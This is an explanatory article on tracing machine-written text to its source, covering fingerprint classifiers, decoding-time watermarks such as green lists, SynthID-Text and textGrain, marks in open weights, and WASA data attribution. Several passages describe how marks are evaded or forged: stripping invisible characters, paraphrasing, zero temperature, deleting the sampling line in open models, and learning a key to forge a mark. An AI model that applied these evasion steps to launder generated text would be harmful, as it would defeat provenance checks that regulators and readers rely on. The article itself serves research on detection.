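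The task affects how recognisable a model is as much as the length of the text does, because a model's fingerprint appears in the choices the prompt leaves open. A classifier that Modarres and colleagues trained on other kinds of prompts identified the source of 95.3% of answers that gave advice or made an argument, but only 35.9% of rewritten passages and 39.4% of texts that combined supplied notes. In the last two tasks, the prompt determined most of the content.

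Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations when few texts come from the suspected model. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which a banned model wrote 100. A test that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others will correctly identify 95 essays and wrongly accuse 99 students. The error rate may also be far higher for some groups. Radvand and colleagues cite a study in which AI-text detectors misclassified 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. They also describe a case in which a commercial detector gave a student's work a 100% score and the university found the student guilty of misconduct. A New York court annulled the finding because the university had failed to consider contrary evidence. Modarres and colleagues warn against using their own method alone to make a decision about an individual.

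A passive fingerprint is more useful for questions about many texts than about one. If a classifier attributes 700 of a website's 1,000 articles to a single model out of eight candidates, errors on individual articles matter less. The total would still be misleading if the articles came from a related model that was not among the eight, because the classifier would make the same mistake on every article.

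### How much of the claim is left

Passive fingerprinting is an exception to Wang and colleagues' statement that image techniques cannot be directly applied to language models. Sun and colleagues used much the same procedure on text as Yu, Davis and Fritz used on images, mainly changing the network to one that takes tokens as input. Marra and colleagues' averaging method needed more adaptation, but it has a counterpart in embeddings. These methods don't require small, unnoticed edits, so Wang and colleagues' premises about such edits don't apply.

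Text offers less evidence per item than images do. A short answer has far fewer tokens than a picture has colour values, and its subject and the rules of grammar determine many of those tokens. This may help explain why image classifiers can separate generators that differ only in their random seed, while text classifiers struggle to distinguish two sizes of the same model. The shortage of evidence makes passive attribution less reliable for text, but not impossible.

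Wang and colleagues want to identify the data provider behind a text, and a model's fingerprint is little help with that. A developer needs a signal that varies with the training data, such as a deliberately added mark.

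## How can a mark be placed in a text without editing it?

A mark can be added while a language model is writing, so nobody has to alter the finished text. Each token comes from a random draw, and whoever runs the program that makes the draw can replace its random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key. The text still reads normally, but someone with the key can later check whether the words fit those numbers.

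The keyed numbers come from a pseudorandom function, which always gives the same output for the same input but looks random to anyone without the key. In the usual method, described in Goldwasser's *Watermarking Notes*, a hash function turns the key and the last few tokens of the text into a random-looking number, which seeds a random number generator. Because this method ignores the prompt and all earlier text, a detector with the key can repeat the calculation from the passage alone, and changing one word affects the calculation only for that word and the next few.

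### Green lists

The simplest scheme to follow is the one that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published in 2023. Before each token, the program takes three steps:

1. It uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
2. It adds a fixed number δ to the score of every green token.
3. It turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, as usual, and draws a token.

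If the green tokens together had probability G before the change, they now have

G · e^δ / (G · e^δ + 1 − G)

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and that "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely to come next. If "grey" is green, "overcast" is red and δ is 2, the model will write "grey" 88% of the time. After a different phrase, "grey" may be red and "overcast" green, so the model doesn't favour "grey" overall. When only one word fits, the change has little effect. A red word with a probability of 99.9% still appears 99.3% of the time.

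The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It works out each token's colour and counts the green ones. If the text has T tokens, g of them are green and green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would produce. With 200 tokens and half the vocabulary green, an unmarked text should have about 100 green tokens. If the detector finds 130, the z-score is 30/√50, or 4.24. Roughly one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

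That figure holds only if the colours of different tokens are independent. A phrase that occurs five times has the same colours each time, so the occurrences aren't separate evidence. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each combination of a token and its preceding words only once.

### Aaronson's race

A green list changes the model's probabilities, which can make its text somewhat worse. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already found a way to avoid this in autumn 2022, while working at OpenAI. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he recalls that he never published a paper about it and that OpenAI decided not to use it, mainly because customers might leave for a competitor whose text had no mark.

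In his scheme, the key and the preceding tokens assign each candidate word v a number R_v between 0 and 1. If the model gives that word probability p_v, the program writes the word with the highest value of

R_v^(1/p_v)

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.5 and 0.8. Raising each number to the power of one over the word's probability gives 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 for "grey" and 0.8^(1/0.4) = 0.57 for "overcast". The program writes "overcast" because its value is higher. With other preceding words, the key would assign different numbers and the program might choose "grey".

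Sander and colleagues explain the formula as a race. Each word runs a lane of random length −ln(R_v) at speed p_v, and the first to finish goes into the text. Likely words run faster, but an unlikely word can win if its lane is short. With lane lengths drawn this way, each word's chance of finishing first is exactly p_v. "Grey" therefore wins 60% of races, as it would in an ordinary draw.

The detector recalculates R for each word in the text and gives it a score of −ln(1 − R). Scores average 1 in unmarked text. They run higher in marked text, because words with a large R are more likely to have won. When the model gave the winning word a probability of 1/k, its average score is

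1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

The average is 1.5 for a word chosen from two equally likely options, and about 2.9 for one chosen from ten. If all 200 tokens of a text were choices between two equally likely words, the total would be around 300. An unmarked text would total about 200, give or take 14.

The model's probabilities affect which word is chosen, but the detector doesn't use them. This is a large practical advantage over Radvand and colleagues' test for unmarked text, which requires those probabilities and works best with the original prompt.

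### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the race with a knockout tournament. The program draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, often drawing the same token more than once. The key assigns each distinct token a 0 or a 1 for every round. In each round the program pairs off the candidates, and the one with the higher number advances. It breaks ties at random, and the last candidate left goes into the text. To detect the mark, a program looks up the numbers for every token and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

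A single round with two candidates is enough to show how this preserves the probabilities. Suppose again that "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4:

- If only "overcast" has a 1, it wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.
- If only "grey" has a 1, "overcast" wins only when both candidates are "overcast", so its probability is 0.4² = 0.16.
- If both words have the same number, the probability stays at 0.40.

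The two unequal cases are equally common and average 0.40, so across all keys "overcast" appears exactly as often as the model intended.

Google tested the mark on part of Gemini's live traffic, comparing how often users gave marked and unmarked answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down across nearly 20 million answers. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and that people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. These ratings are a crude measure because they would not detect a change that users didn't care about. They do rule out a loss of quality large enough to annoy many people, which is the kind of loss OpenAI worried about in 2022.

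These marks spread quickly in 2026 because the EU's AI Act has required providers to make generated text detectable by machine since August 2. Aaronson writes that SynthID is in all of Google's Gemini text models. Anthropic chose a version of SynthID's method for Claude, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that carry the mark. OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that textGrain will become the default for eligible ChatGPT users in the EU and that business customers elsewhere can switch it on.

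Few people can check for these marks. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers, and OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations. A teacher with a suspicious essay usually has to use a classifier that looks for passive fingerprints instead.

### From what readers notice to what the probabilities are

An image watermark is imperceptible if people don't see the change. Aaronson's method and SynthID-Text have no unmarked original to compare with, so their developers instead promise that the watermark is distortion-free, meaning that, averaged over all possible keys, every output has the same probability as it would without the mark. This is a mathematical property of the method, so testing it doesn't require human readers.

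The blogger John Gruber objected that a program could hardly encode a signal in the choice of words without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replies that the unmarked document "was only ever a cloud of probabilities" until somebody sampled from it. A marked answer will usually differ from an unmarked answer to the same question, just as two unmarked answers will usually differ from each other. Anthropic compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves vary as much as they would with dice, but someone who knows pi could work out afterwards where they came from.

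Wang and colleagues' premises about small changes to text don't apply here, because the developer works with the model's probabilities before any word exists.

The promise holds only when "averaged over all possible keys", but a company uses one key, or a few, for a long time. In the example above, "overcast" had a probability of 0.64 under some keys and 0.16 under others. With a fixed key, it will always have the same one of those probabilities after the same few words. In Aaronson's original method, the key and the preceding tokens fix every R, so even the whole answer is the same when a model is given the same prompt twice.

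Repetition within one answer causes a related problem. Computer code and long chains of reasoning often repeat short sequences of tokens, and each repeat would reuse the same random numbers. Each word then has the right probability on its own, but the answer as a whole doesn't, because choices that should be independent are linked. Sander and colleagues call such a text single-token but not single-sequence distortion-free. SynthID-Text avoids this by switching to ordinary random numbers whenever a sequence repeats.

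Newer methods also keep some fresh randomness at every step, so that answers vary. TextGrain lets the key determine only a set fraction of each choice. Meta's TextSeal randomly picks one of two keys for each token. Its detector has no record of which key was used, so it averages the scores for both, which weakens the evidence. TextSeal2 blends the two keys into one set of numbers, then mixes in noise.

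Sander and colleagues, who built TextSeal2, compared these methods on 200-token answers from one open model, Qwen3.5-9B. They adjusted the methods to give equally varied answers and allowed one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked texts. They also tested speculative decoding, a common time-saving technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

| Method | Answers detected | With speculative decoding |
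|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

The losses come from tokens that the large model substitutes for rejected drafts. These tokens made up about a third of the text, and the other methods leave them unmarked or mark them under a different key. TextSeal2 marks them by running a second race among the losers of the first, over the distance each had left, since those distances still have the randomness the method needs. TextGrain reached 84% with its own procedure for speculative decoding, but the large model then accepted fewer drafts. These figures are weak evidence of how well Gemini's or Claude's marks work in practice, since each company chooses its own settings.

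### Undetectable marks

Outsiders can still find signs of a distortion-free mark. One could ask a model to choose between two words thousands of times, changing the earlier part of the prompt but keeping the last few tokens the same. If the model's preference depended strangely on those last tokens, the outsider would have good reason to suspect a watermark. With enough samples, some attackers can also learn which words a key favours and forge a company's mark in text its model didn't write.

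Cryptographers use a stricter standard. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original, however many queries it makes and however it chooses them. Course notes from MIT make this kind of limit precise by defining a pseudorandom function as one that an efficient program can distinguish from true randomness with an advantage of at most 2^(−λ), where the designer chooses λ. At λ = 128, the advantage is too small to matter.

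Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir achieved this in 2023 by changing where the seed comes from. Their program writes the opening of an answer with ordinary random numbers, until the opening is so unpredictable that the model will almost certainly never produce it again. It then uses that opening and the key to generate the numbers for the rest. If there are 2¹²⁸ equally likely openings, the chance that any two of a million answers share one is about 10⁻²⁷. An outsider will almost certainly never see the key used twice on the same input, so there is no pattern to find.

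With this protection, a short answer may end before it has become unpredictable enough to carry a mark, and a detector has to recover the opening exactly to read the rest. Companies that want to mark short answers, or text that people will edit, therefore have a reason to settle for distortion-free marks with a seed of only a few words.

### Text with few choices

All of these methods need the model to have a choice. Entropy, given here in bits, measures how much choice it has. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit. If one word has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. If only one word is possible, the entropy is zero.

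Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free method can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy the key removes from it. Each bit of evidence halves the probability of a chance match, so matching the green-list example's probability of one in 90,000 takes about 16.5 bits. That requires at least 17 tokens at 1 bit of entropy per token and more than 200 at 0.08 bits, even if the key removes all the entropy and the answers no longer vary.

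Some texts leave almost no choice of words in which to place a mark. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) gives the example of asking for Shakespeare's most famous saying, where the best response is "To be, or not to be". Any other wording would be wrong, and the correct wording is the same whether a person or a model typed it. Anthropic gives similar examples, such as the word that follows "2 + 2 =" or the last word of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. When Claude corrects only the grammar of somebody's essay, it may change too few words for a mark to be detected.

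It is less clear whether computer code has enough entropy. Anthropic expects a weaker mark in code, because much of it has to be exact. Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of entropy, since programmers can choose the names of variables, the spacing and whether to write a+b or b+a. Both can be right, because a 2,000-line program contains many arbitrary choices while a three-line function may contain none. A house style that dictates names and spacing would remove some of the choices Aaronson lists.

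Measurements from textGrain show that detection depends heavily on a text's subject. Rijo reports that, with a target of one false alarm per 100 unmarked texts, OpenAI detected about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI described the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower". The EU's rules make some allowance for length by exempting very short text, Information Age reported.

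Users can also remove the choice by changing a setting called temperature, which controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the key has no effect. Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not mark text reliably when a customer changes the temperature or two related settings.

A detector can find a mark more easily in a text that mixes free and forced choices if it gives the forced ones less weight. If only one token in ten is a free choice between two words, the unweighted score of a 200-token text marked by Aaronson's method will exceed the average for unmarked text by about 10, which is less than the usual variation of 14. TextSeal's detector can use a second language model to estimate how free each choice was and weight it accordingly. That model has to be run on every text, and its estimates will be off without the prompt.

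### Naming one source among many

Identifying whose mark a text carries is harder than detecting a mark, because trying more keys raises the chance of a false match. In the green-list example, the detector tried one key and found a match that would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 texts. Suppose a company has given each of 1,000 customers a separate key, and an investigator tries them all on a text. The probability that at least one unrelated key matches this well is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, 1,000 × 0.000011, or about 1%. The match is still fairly good evidence, but much weaker than when only one key was tried.

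More text can bring the bound back down to 0.00001, which requires z to rise from 4.24 to about 5.6. If 65% of the tokens are still green, that takes about 350 tokens instead of 200. With a million customers, it would take about 500. The length needed grows slowly with the number of sources, but the detector's computation grows in direct proportion, since it has to try every key.

The alternative is a multi-bit watermark, which encodes a message such as a customer number. In one design, each token carries one bit of the message, with green tokens favoured for a 1 and red tokens for a 0. The detector decides each bit by a majority vote among the tokens that carry it. A 20-bit message can distinguish about a million customers. In a 200-token text each bit gets ten votes, and if each vote is right 65% of the time, the majority will be right about 83% of the time. The chance of reading all 20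 bits correctly is then about 2%, compared with 98% for a 2,000-token text.

Error-correcting codes, which add carefully chosen redundant bits, can do much better than a simple vote, but information theory sets a ceiling. When each token gives a binary answer that is right with probability 0.65, it can carry at most

1 − H(0.65) = 0.066 bits

where H is the entropy of a choice with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. A 20-bit customer number therefore needs at least 300 tokens. The 100-bit string that Yu and colleagues hid in every image would need about 1,500, or roughly two pages of prose. A stronger mark would raise the ceiling, and a text with less freedom of wording would lower it.

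In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) marked a model's internal calculations instead of its random choice of tokens. At every token, they added a fixed random vector to the numbers in one of the model's middle layers, using a different vector for each copy of the model. To identify which copy wrote a text, they fed the finished text back into the model and had a classifier examine the same layer. With two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, this scored 99.1 out of 100 on whole texts. A much smaller model scored about 85, and identification became harder with more copies. They suggest that adding several vectors at once could carry a multi-bit message, with N vectors encoding 2^N identities, but they haven't shown how many identities a text of a given length could encode.

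Companies that currently mark their text don't use the mark to identify customers. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing about users or their organisations, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI mark. Aaronson thinks a mark could at least include the model's name and perhaps the date. One of his readers expects companies to add user IDs as soon as there is room for them. The limited room in short messages gives users some protection against that, but long documents offer little.

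### Models that anyone can download

All the methods that control the draw depend on the developer running the program that makes the draw. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers. They can then remove the mark by making the draw with ordinary random numbers, which may only require deleting a line of code.

The mark therefore has to be in the weights. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, describe two main ways to put it there. One is to train the model to imitate the output of a watermarked model, until it favours the same words without any help from the key. The other is to edit the weights directly. A method called GaussMark adds a small amount of random noise ε, with standard deviation σ, to some of them. Its detector calculates the gradient g of the text's log-probability, which lists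 how much more or less likely the text would become if each of those weights increased slightly. It then checks whether the gradient lines up with the noise:

Z = (ε · g) / (σ · ‖g‖)

Weights are real numbers, so a developer can add a faint pattern of noise to billions of them, much as Yu and colleagues' encoder adds a pattern to pixels. For a text unrelated to the noise, the test statistic Z behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so a value above 4 is strong evidence of the mark. This test resembles the one Marra and colleagues used on images, which correlated a residual with a fingerprint.

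People who download a model often change it, usually for reasons other than removing a watermark. They round the weights to save memory (quantization), delete the less important ones (pruning), average them with another model's (merging) or train the model further on their own material. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the existing methods against all four kinds of change. Most marks survived some of them, but none survived all four. They left Aaronson's method out of the tests because a model trained to reproduce the method's mark writes noticeably worse.

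Even a durable mark would identify text only from models that apply one. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to avoid a company's watermark can use an open model without one, and that the best of these are already close to commercial models in quality.

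## Can a generated text be traced to the training data behind it?

A mark that identifies a data provider has to change with the content of the text, even when one model writes all of it. Wang and colleagues designed WASA to produce such marks, and the July 2025 version of their paper contains their fullest tests.

### Ten characters that nobody sees

WASA involves data providers who contribute text, an operator who trains a model on it, and users who want to know where an answer came from. The operator, whom Wang and colleagues assume to be honest, gives each provider a string of ten invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every letter and symbol, includes several such characters. Two examples are the zero-width space, which marks where a line may break, and "invisible times", which marks that two mathematical symbols are multiplied.

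WASA uses ten-character strings built from six such characters, which gives 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible strings. Each string therefore carries 25.8 bits. To carry as much, a mark made of synonyms would need about 26 words with two acceptable forms each, while WASA's string fits inside one sentence without changing any words.

The operator marks only some sentences. A sentence such as "We now turn to the results" could come from any provider, so linking it to one of them would teach the model little. Wang and colleagues used TF-IDF scores to find each provider's most distinctive sentences and inserted the string at a random position in each of the top 20%. Accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 71.4% when they chose the sentences at random and 72.2% when they marked every sentence. Marking every sentence also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

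### Teaching a model to emit the right string

The researchers took existing models, such as GPT-2 Large from 2019, and trained them further on the marked text. They also gave each model a second output layer. When the finished model writes, it works as follows:

1. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h.
2. The ordinary output layer uses h to give every word token a score, and the program draws one.
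3. If the program draws a special token that announces a mark, it switches to the second layer, which scores only the six invisible characters.
4. After ten of these characters, it returns to the ordinary layer.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

Loss = Loss_words + Loss_mark

Loss_words = −Σ log P_u(uⱼ | everything before uⱼ)

Loss_mark = −Σⱼ₌₁¹⁰ log P_w(wⱼ | the text before the mark, w₁ … wⱼ₋₁)

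Here uⱼ is a word token, wⱼ is the jth character of the mark, and P_u and P_w are the probabilities from the two output layers.

If the model gives all six characters equal probability at every step, the second loss is 10 × ln 6, or about 17.9. If it memorises the strings of ten equally common providers but can't distinguish their texts, it gives the right string a probability of one tenth, and the loss falls to ln 10, or about 2.3. To reduce the loss further, it has to identify the provider from the preceding text. Most of the fall in the loss therefore comes from memorising strings, but the last part comes from learning to classify text, which is what matters for attribution.

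The second layer makes a large difference. The full system identified the right provider 74.8% of the time, compared with 45.7% for an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same marked text. Giving the invisible characters their own embeddings but no separate output layer didn't improve on the ordinary GPT-2, with an accuracy of 44.0%.

### How often it names the right provider

In the main experiment, the providers were ten fields of research on the preprint site arXiv, such as astrophysics, quantum physics and computer vision. Wang and colleagues took 50 marked sentences from each field, removed the marks and gave the model the first 200 characters of each sentence. The model continued each one for 100 tokens. If it produced no mark, the researchers forced one by adding the special token at the end. They counted an attribution as correct if the mark belonged to the field that the opening came from.

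GPT-2 identified the right field 74.8% of the time. In the first version of their paper, in 2023, Wang and colleagues compared this only with random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. Their 2024 revision made a more demanding comparison with BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Using BM25 to search the providers' papers for the generated text found the right field 54.7% of the time. The 2025 version added a set of embedding-based classifiers, which were right 52.8% of the time.

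Newer models did slightly better, with 77.4% for Llama 2 and 80.2% for Llama 3. Accuracy fell as the number of providers grew:

| Providers | Search engine | WASA, GPT-2 | WASA, Llama 2 | Right provider in Llama 2's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.1% | 74.8% | 77.4% | 99.4% |
| 25 | 46.1% | 66.5% | 72.4% | 96.6% |
| 50 | 26.9% | 56.4% | 63.2% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 19.9% | 45.1% | 49.9% | 82.3% |

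The search figures are for text generated by Llama 2. The 82.3% with 100 providers is a much stronger result than the 99.4% with ten in the last column, because five random guesses would include the right provider only 5% of the time with 100 providers, but half the time with ten. In a test with 500 Reddit forums as the providers, the top-ranked provider was correct 35.7% of the time for Llama 2 and 19.0% for the search engine.

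Providers are easiest to separate when they write about different things. On Wikipedia text sorted by subject, WASA scored 90.8% and the search engine 86.0%. On film reviews by ten people, where everyone writes about the same subject, WASA fell to 67.2% and the search engine to 29.6%. WASA's model had evidently learned something about each reviewer's style as well as their subject matter. WASA did worse on short texts, identifying the right forum 50.8% of the time in a test on Reddit comments that averaged about 18 tokens.

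The marks reduce quality only slightly by most measures. GPT-2's perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from 12.5 to 12.7. GPT-4's average rating for the naturalness of the writing fell more, from 7.7 to 6.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the invisible characters, which GPT-4 can process but people can't see.

### After somebody deletes the characters

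Anyone can delete all six invisible characters from a document with search-and-replace. Wang and colleagues address this by regenerating the mark. The operator gives the cleaned text back to the model, makes it produce a new string, and checks which provider that string belongs to. With GPT-2 and ten fields, this identified the right provider 71.6% of the time, about three percentage points less than reading the original marks.

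They then altered the text as well as stripping it:

| Further change to the stripped text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.6% |
| 20% of words deleted | 70.0% |
| 20% of words replaced with synonyms | 69.2% |
| Random words inserted, 20% of the text's length | 65.1% |
| Characters inserted, at 10% strength | 61.0% |
| Characters deleted, at 10% strength | 60.2% |

Two paraphrasing programs, tested on the Llama 2 version, lowered its accuracy from 77.4% to 69.2% and 75.6%.

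These figures show that the model can still recognise a physics paper, or a machine-written imitation of one, after someone has changed a fifth of its words. Wang and colleagues present them as evidence that WASA is robust, but they don't show that the mark itself is robust, because it is gone by this point. The model is acting as a classifier that maps text to providers, and the invisible string is the label it outputs.

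The errors fit this description, since the model wrote valid marks but often chose the wrong one. Of 500 marks in the main experiment, an average of 374 belonged to the right field and 126 to a wrong one. None was garbled.

It is therefore unclear how much the marks add. A fair test would compare WASA with a modern classifier trained on the same sentences, with one output per provider instead of a string of characters. The classifiers in the 2025 paper are a weaker comparison because they use embeddings from a general-purpose BERT model that was not trained further on the providers' text. Wang and colleagues also suggest that an operator could give the source when the model answers, before anyone can tamper with the text. But the operator could then display the provider's name without using hidden characters.

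The characters are useful when a text reaches someone with its mark intact and that person has the decoder but not the model. However, the person has to trust the mark, and nothing prevents forgery. A mark has no secret key or signature, so anyone with a marked text can copy the string into another document and falsely link that document to a provider's data. The operator could check by removing the mark from the document and regenerating it, but regeneration is wrong 28% of the time even for text with a genuine mark, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of forgery.

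### A harder task than marking a GAN

WASA resembles the method Yu and colleagues used to mark GANs through their training images, but each GAN had only one string to reproduce. The difficulty was getting the GAN to copy a faint pattern of pixel changes. A language model can copy ten characters perfectly because they are ordinary tokens, but it has to generate the characters that identify the right source.

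The two marks also fail differently. A moderately damaged picture keeps enough of its string to identify the model, while a WASA mark stays whole until someone removes it entirely. An image mark is mixed in with the colour values that make up the picture, whereas WASA's invisible characters sit between the letters, where a simple program can find every one of them. Readers notice neither mark, but that is little indication of how hard each is to remove.

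### What counts as the true source

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct source, but a generated text isn't labeled with one. Wang and colleagues used the provider of the prompt. If the model continued the opening of a sentence from an astrophysics paper, they counted astrophysics as the source.

They checked this rule by asking GPT-4 to sort 500 generated texts into the ten fields, and its answers agreed with the rule 89.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 81.6% when the prompts came from unmarked training sentences, and to 75.0% when they came from papers the model hadn't trained on. The main experiment used the type of prompt with the highest agreement. GPT-4 could also name up to three fields when it was unsure, which would make agreement easier if any of the three counted. Because GPT-4 only classified the texts by field, its answers can't show which training papers influenced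 the model.

A causal test would change the training data and see what happens to the output. Pang and colleagues define training-data attribution without marks in roughly this way, as a search for the part of the training set, T₀, to which the probability of the output y is most sensitive:

argmax over T₀ of ∂P(y | model trained on T) / ∂T₀

For example, suppose a model trained on every provider's data would produce a certain paragraph with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. Retraining it without provider A's data would lower that probability to 10⁻⁴⁴, making the paragraph 10,000 times less likely. Retraining it without provider B's data would only halve the probability. The paragraph therefore depends mainly on A's data, even if it reads more like B's writing.

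Pang and colleagues' formula for marks leaves out this sensitivity. They assume that the model and the mark are independent once the output is known, and that everything except the mark is equally likely for every candidate source. The calculation then reduces to finding the source whose mark is most probable given the output. This is reasonable if the mark reflects the data's influence on the output, but in WASA the model generates the mark based on how closely the text resembles a provider's data. Wang and colleagues define a source as the provider whose data "correlates the most" with the text.

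A generated text can easily correlate with a provider's data without having been influenced by it. GPT-2 was trained on a large amount of web text before it was trained on any provider's papers, and could already generate a plausible sentence about galaxies. After the extra training, it would probably attach the astrophysics mark to such a sentence whether or not the astrophysics papers had made the sentence more likely. Training GPT-2 with WASA took about eight hours, so measuring each provider's influence by retraining it ten times, leaving out one provider each time, would take about 80. That would be practical for ten providers and a small model, but not for 500 providers and a large one. Researchers can instead use gradients to estimate the effect of removing data without retraining, but this loses some accuracy.

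Some of the accuracy may also come from the prompt. When Wang and colleagues halved the prompt to 100 characters, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.9%, but making the generated text four times as long hardly changed it, at 74.6%. This could be because a longer prompt keeps the continuation closer to its subject, and because text that follows a mark can't influence it. But the model processes the prompt as well as its own text before it generates the mark, so the experiment can't show whether it is recognising the source of the generated text or of the prompt. If a user pastes in a page of *Dracula* and asks for more, the model might produce *Dracula*'s mark because of the pasted page alone.

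### Answers that belong to no provider

Much of what a chatbot writes doesn't derive mainly from any registered provider. Wang and colleagues tested this case by training a model on data from ten providers, only five of whom had their data marked. The model put marks on 87.6% of the sentences it generated from the marked providers' prompts and on 12% of those it generated from the unmarked providers' prompts. The marks in the second group were all false attributions, because each named one of the five marked providers.

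A rate of 12% matters a lot if most answers have no registered source. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, and 100 of them derive from registered providers. At these rates, it would mark about 88 of the 100 and 108 of the other 900. More than half the marks would be wrong, even without counting any that name the wrong registered provider. If the operator paid providers for each mark, most of the money would go to people whose work wasn't involved.

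The real rate could be higher or lower. In the experiment, the model had just trained on the five unmarked providers' text, which may have taught it to leave similar text unmarked. The operator can also make the problem worse by forcing a mark whenever a user asks for a source, since the model then has to name a provider.

### Finding out whether data was used at all

Checking whether a model was trained on a provider's data is easier than tracing a particular text to its source. Wang and colleagues tested this by prompting a model with 50 sentences from each of twenty fields, ten of which they had used in training. The model produced the right string between 32 and 43 times out of 50 on average for the fields used in training, and never for the others.

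The perfect score on unused fields was almost guaranteed, because the model had never seen those fields' strings and could have produced the right one out of 60 million only by luck. The test also assumes that the data reached the model through an operator who marked it and kept the marks. A company that copies a publisher's website without permission can delete the invisible characters before training, leaving the model no string to reproduce.

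A mark made of ordinary words is harder to filter out. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander (2024) found that training one model on another's watermarked output leaves a detectable trace. An investigator who has the suspect model's weights can detect this trace at p < 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Earlier methods needed the exact text under suspicion or gave no reliable error rate.

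Watermarked training data leaves a weak trace in a model's output, but an investigator can detect it by collecting enough of that output. Suppose a green-list watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 88%, and a second model trains on text of which 5% is marked. If the model matches the average rate in its training data, it will choose green tokens about 51.9% of the time. In a 200-token answer, that is about four extra green tokens, while chance alone typically moves the count by seven. Over 12,600 token choices, the same excess gives p = 10⁻⁵. An investigator can therefore show that a model trained on watermarked text, but not that any particular answer derives from that text.

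Authors can also plant a mark in the content of a text, as mapmakers have long done by drawing streets that don't exist to catch people who copy their maps. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) added passages about an invented entity with invented attributes to the training data. The passages read like normal prose, so a filter that looks for strange strings is less likely to remove them. The knowledge survived further pretraining and fine-tuning.

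The owner checks for the mark by asking the model about the invented entity, which requires no access to the model's weights or probabilities. Suppose the owner asks 20 questions with four possible answers each. A model that wasn't trained on the passages would get about five right by guessing, and would get 15 or more right only about once in 260,000 tries. The drawback is that the owner has to publish false statements, which would be a bigger problem for a medical journal than for a novelist. Like Sander's test, this one can detect that a model was trained on the data but can't trace an ordinary answer to it.

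### Training a model to cite its documents

Khalifa and colleagues used a more direct method in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They attached an identifier to each training document so that the model would learn to associate it with the document's contents. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions and give the identifier of a supporting document. Each identifier is visible and refers to a single document, unlike WASA's hidden strings, which refer to large collections.

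Their test documents described invented people, so the model could have learned about these people only from the documents it was supposed to cite. This avoids one of the problems with WASA's experiments. The method worked without greatly harming the model's general ability to predict text, but it depended on training with varied copies of the documents. In real training data, a well-known fact may appear in thousands of documents, so no single identifier is the right one. A citation is also a prediction, so the model can get it wrong. But a reader can open the cited document and check whether it supports the answer, which a WASA mark doesn't allow.

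### Searching for copied words

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the complete training data of the institute's OLMo models, trillions of tokens in all, for passages that match an answer word for word. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows the user the documents that contain them. It uses no marks and trains no classifier.

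A suffix array makes searching the training data for a phrase fast enough to use in a chat. It is a list of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching four trillion tokens takes about 42 steps.

The method works because text is discrete, which is also why it is hard to hide a mark in text. Two documents can contain exactly the same 20 words, and a computer can confirm the match without a similarity threshold. Generated pictures almost never repeat a block of training pixels exactly, and changing every colour value by one level would break any exact match. Searching for copied images therefore requires an approximate measure of similarity and a threshold.

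A longer match between a generated text and the training data is stronger evidence of copying. If each token of ordinary prose carries about 5 bits of information and tokens are independent, a given eight-token phrase would appear about four times by chance in four trillion tokens, so a match that short is no evidence of copying. A given 16-token phrase would have about a one in 300 billion chance of appearing at all. Real prose contains many stock phrases and quotations, which make long matches far more common than this.

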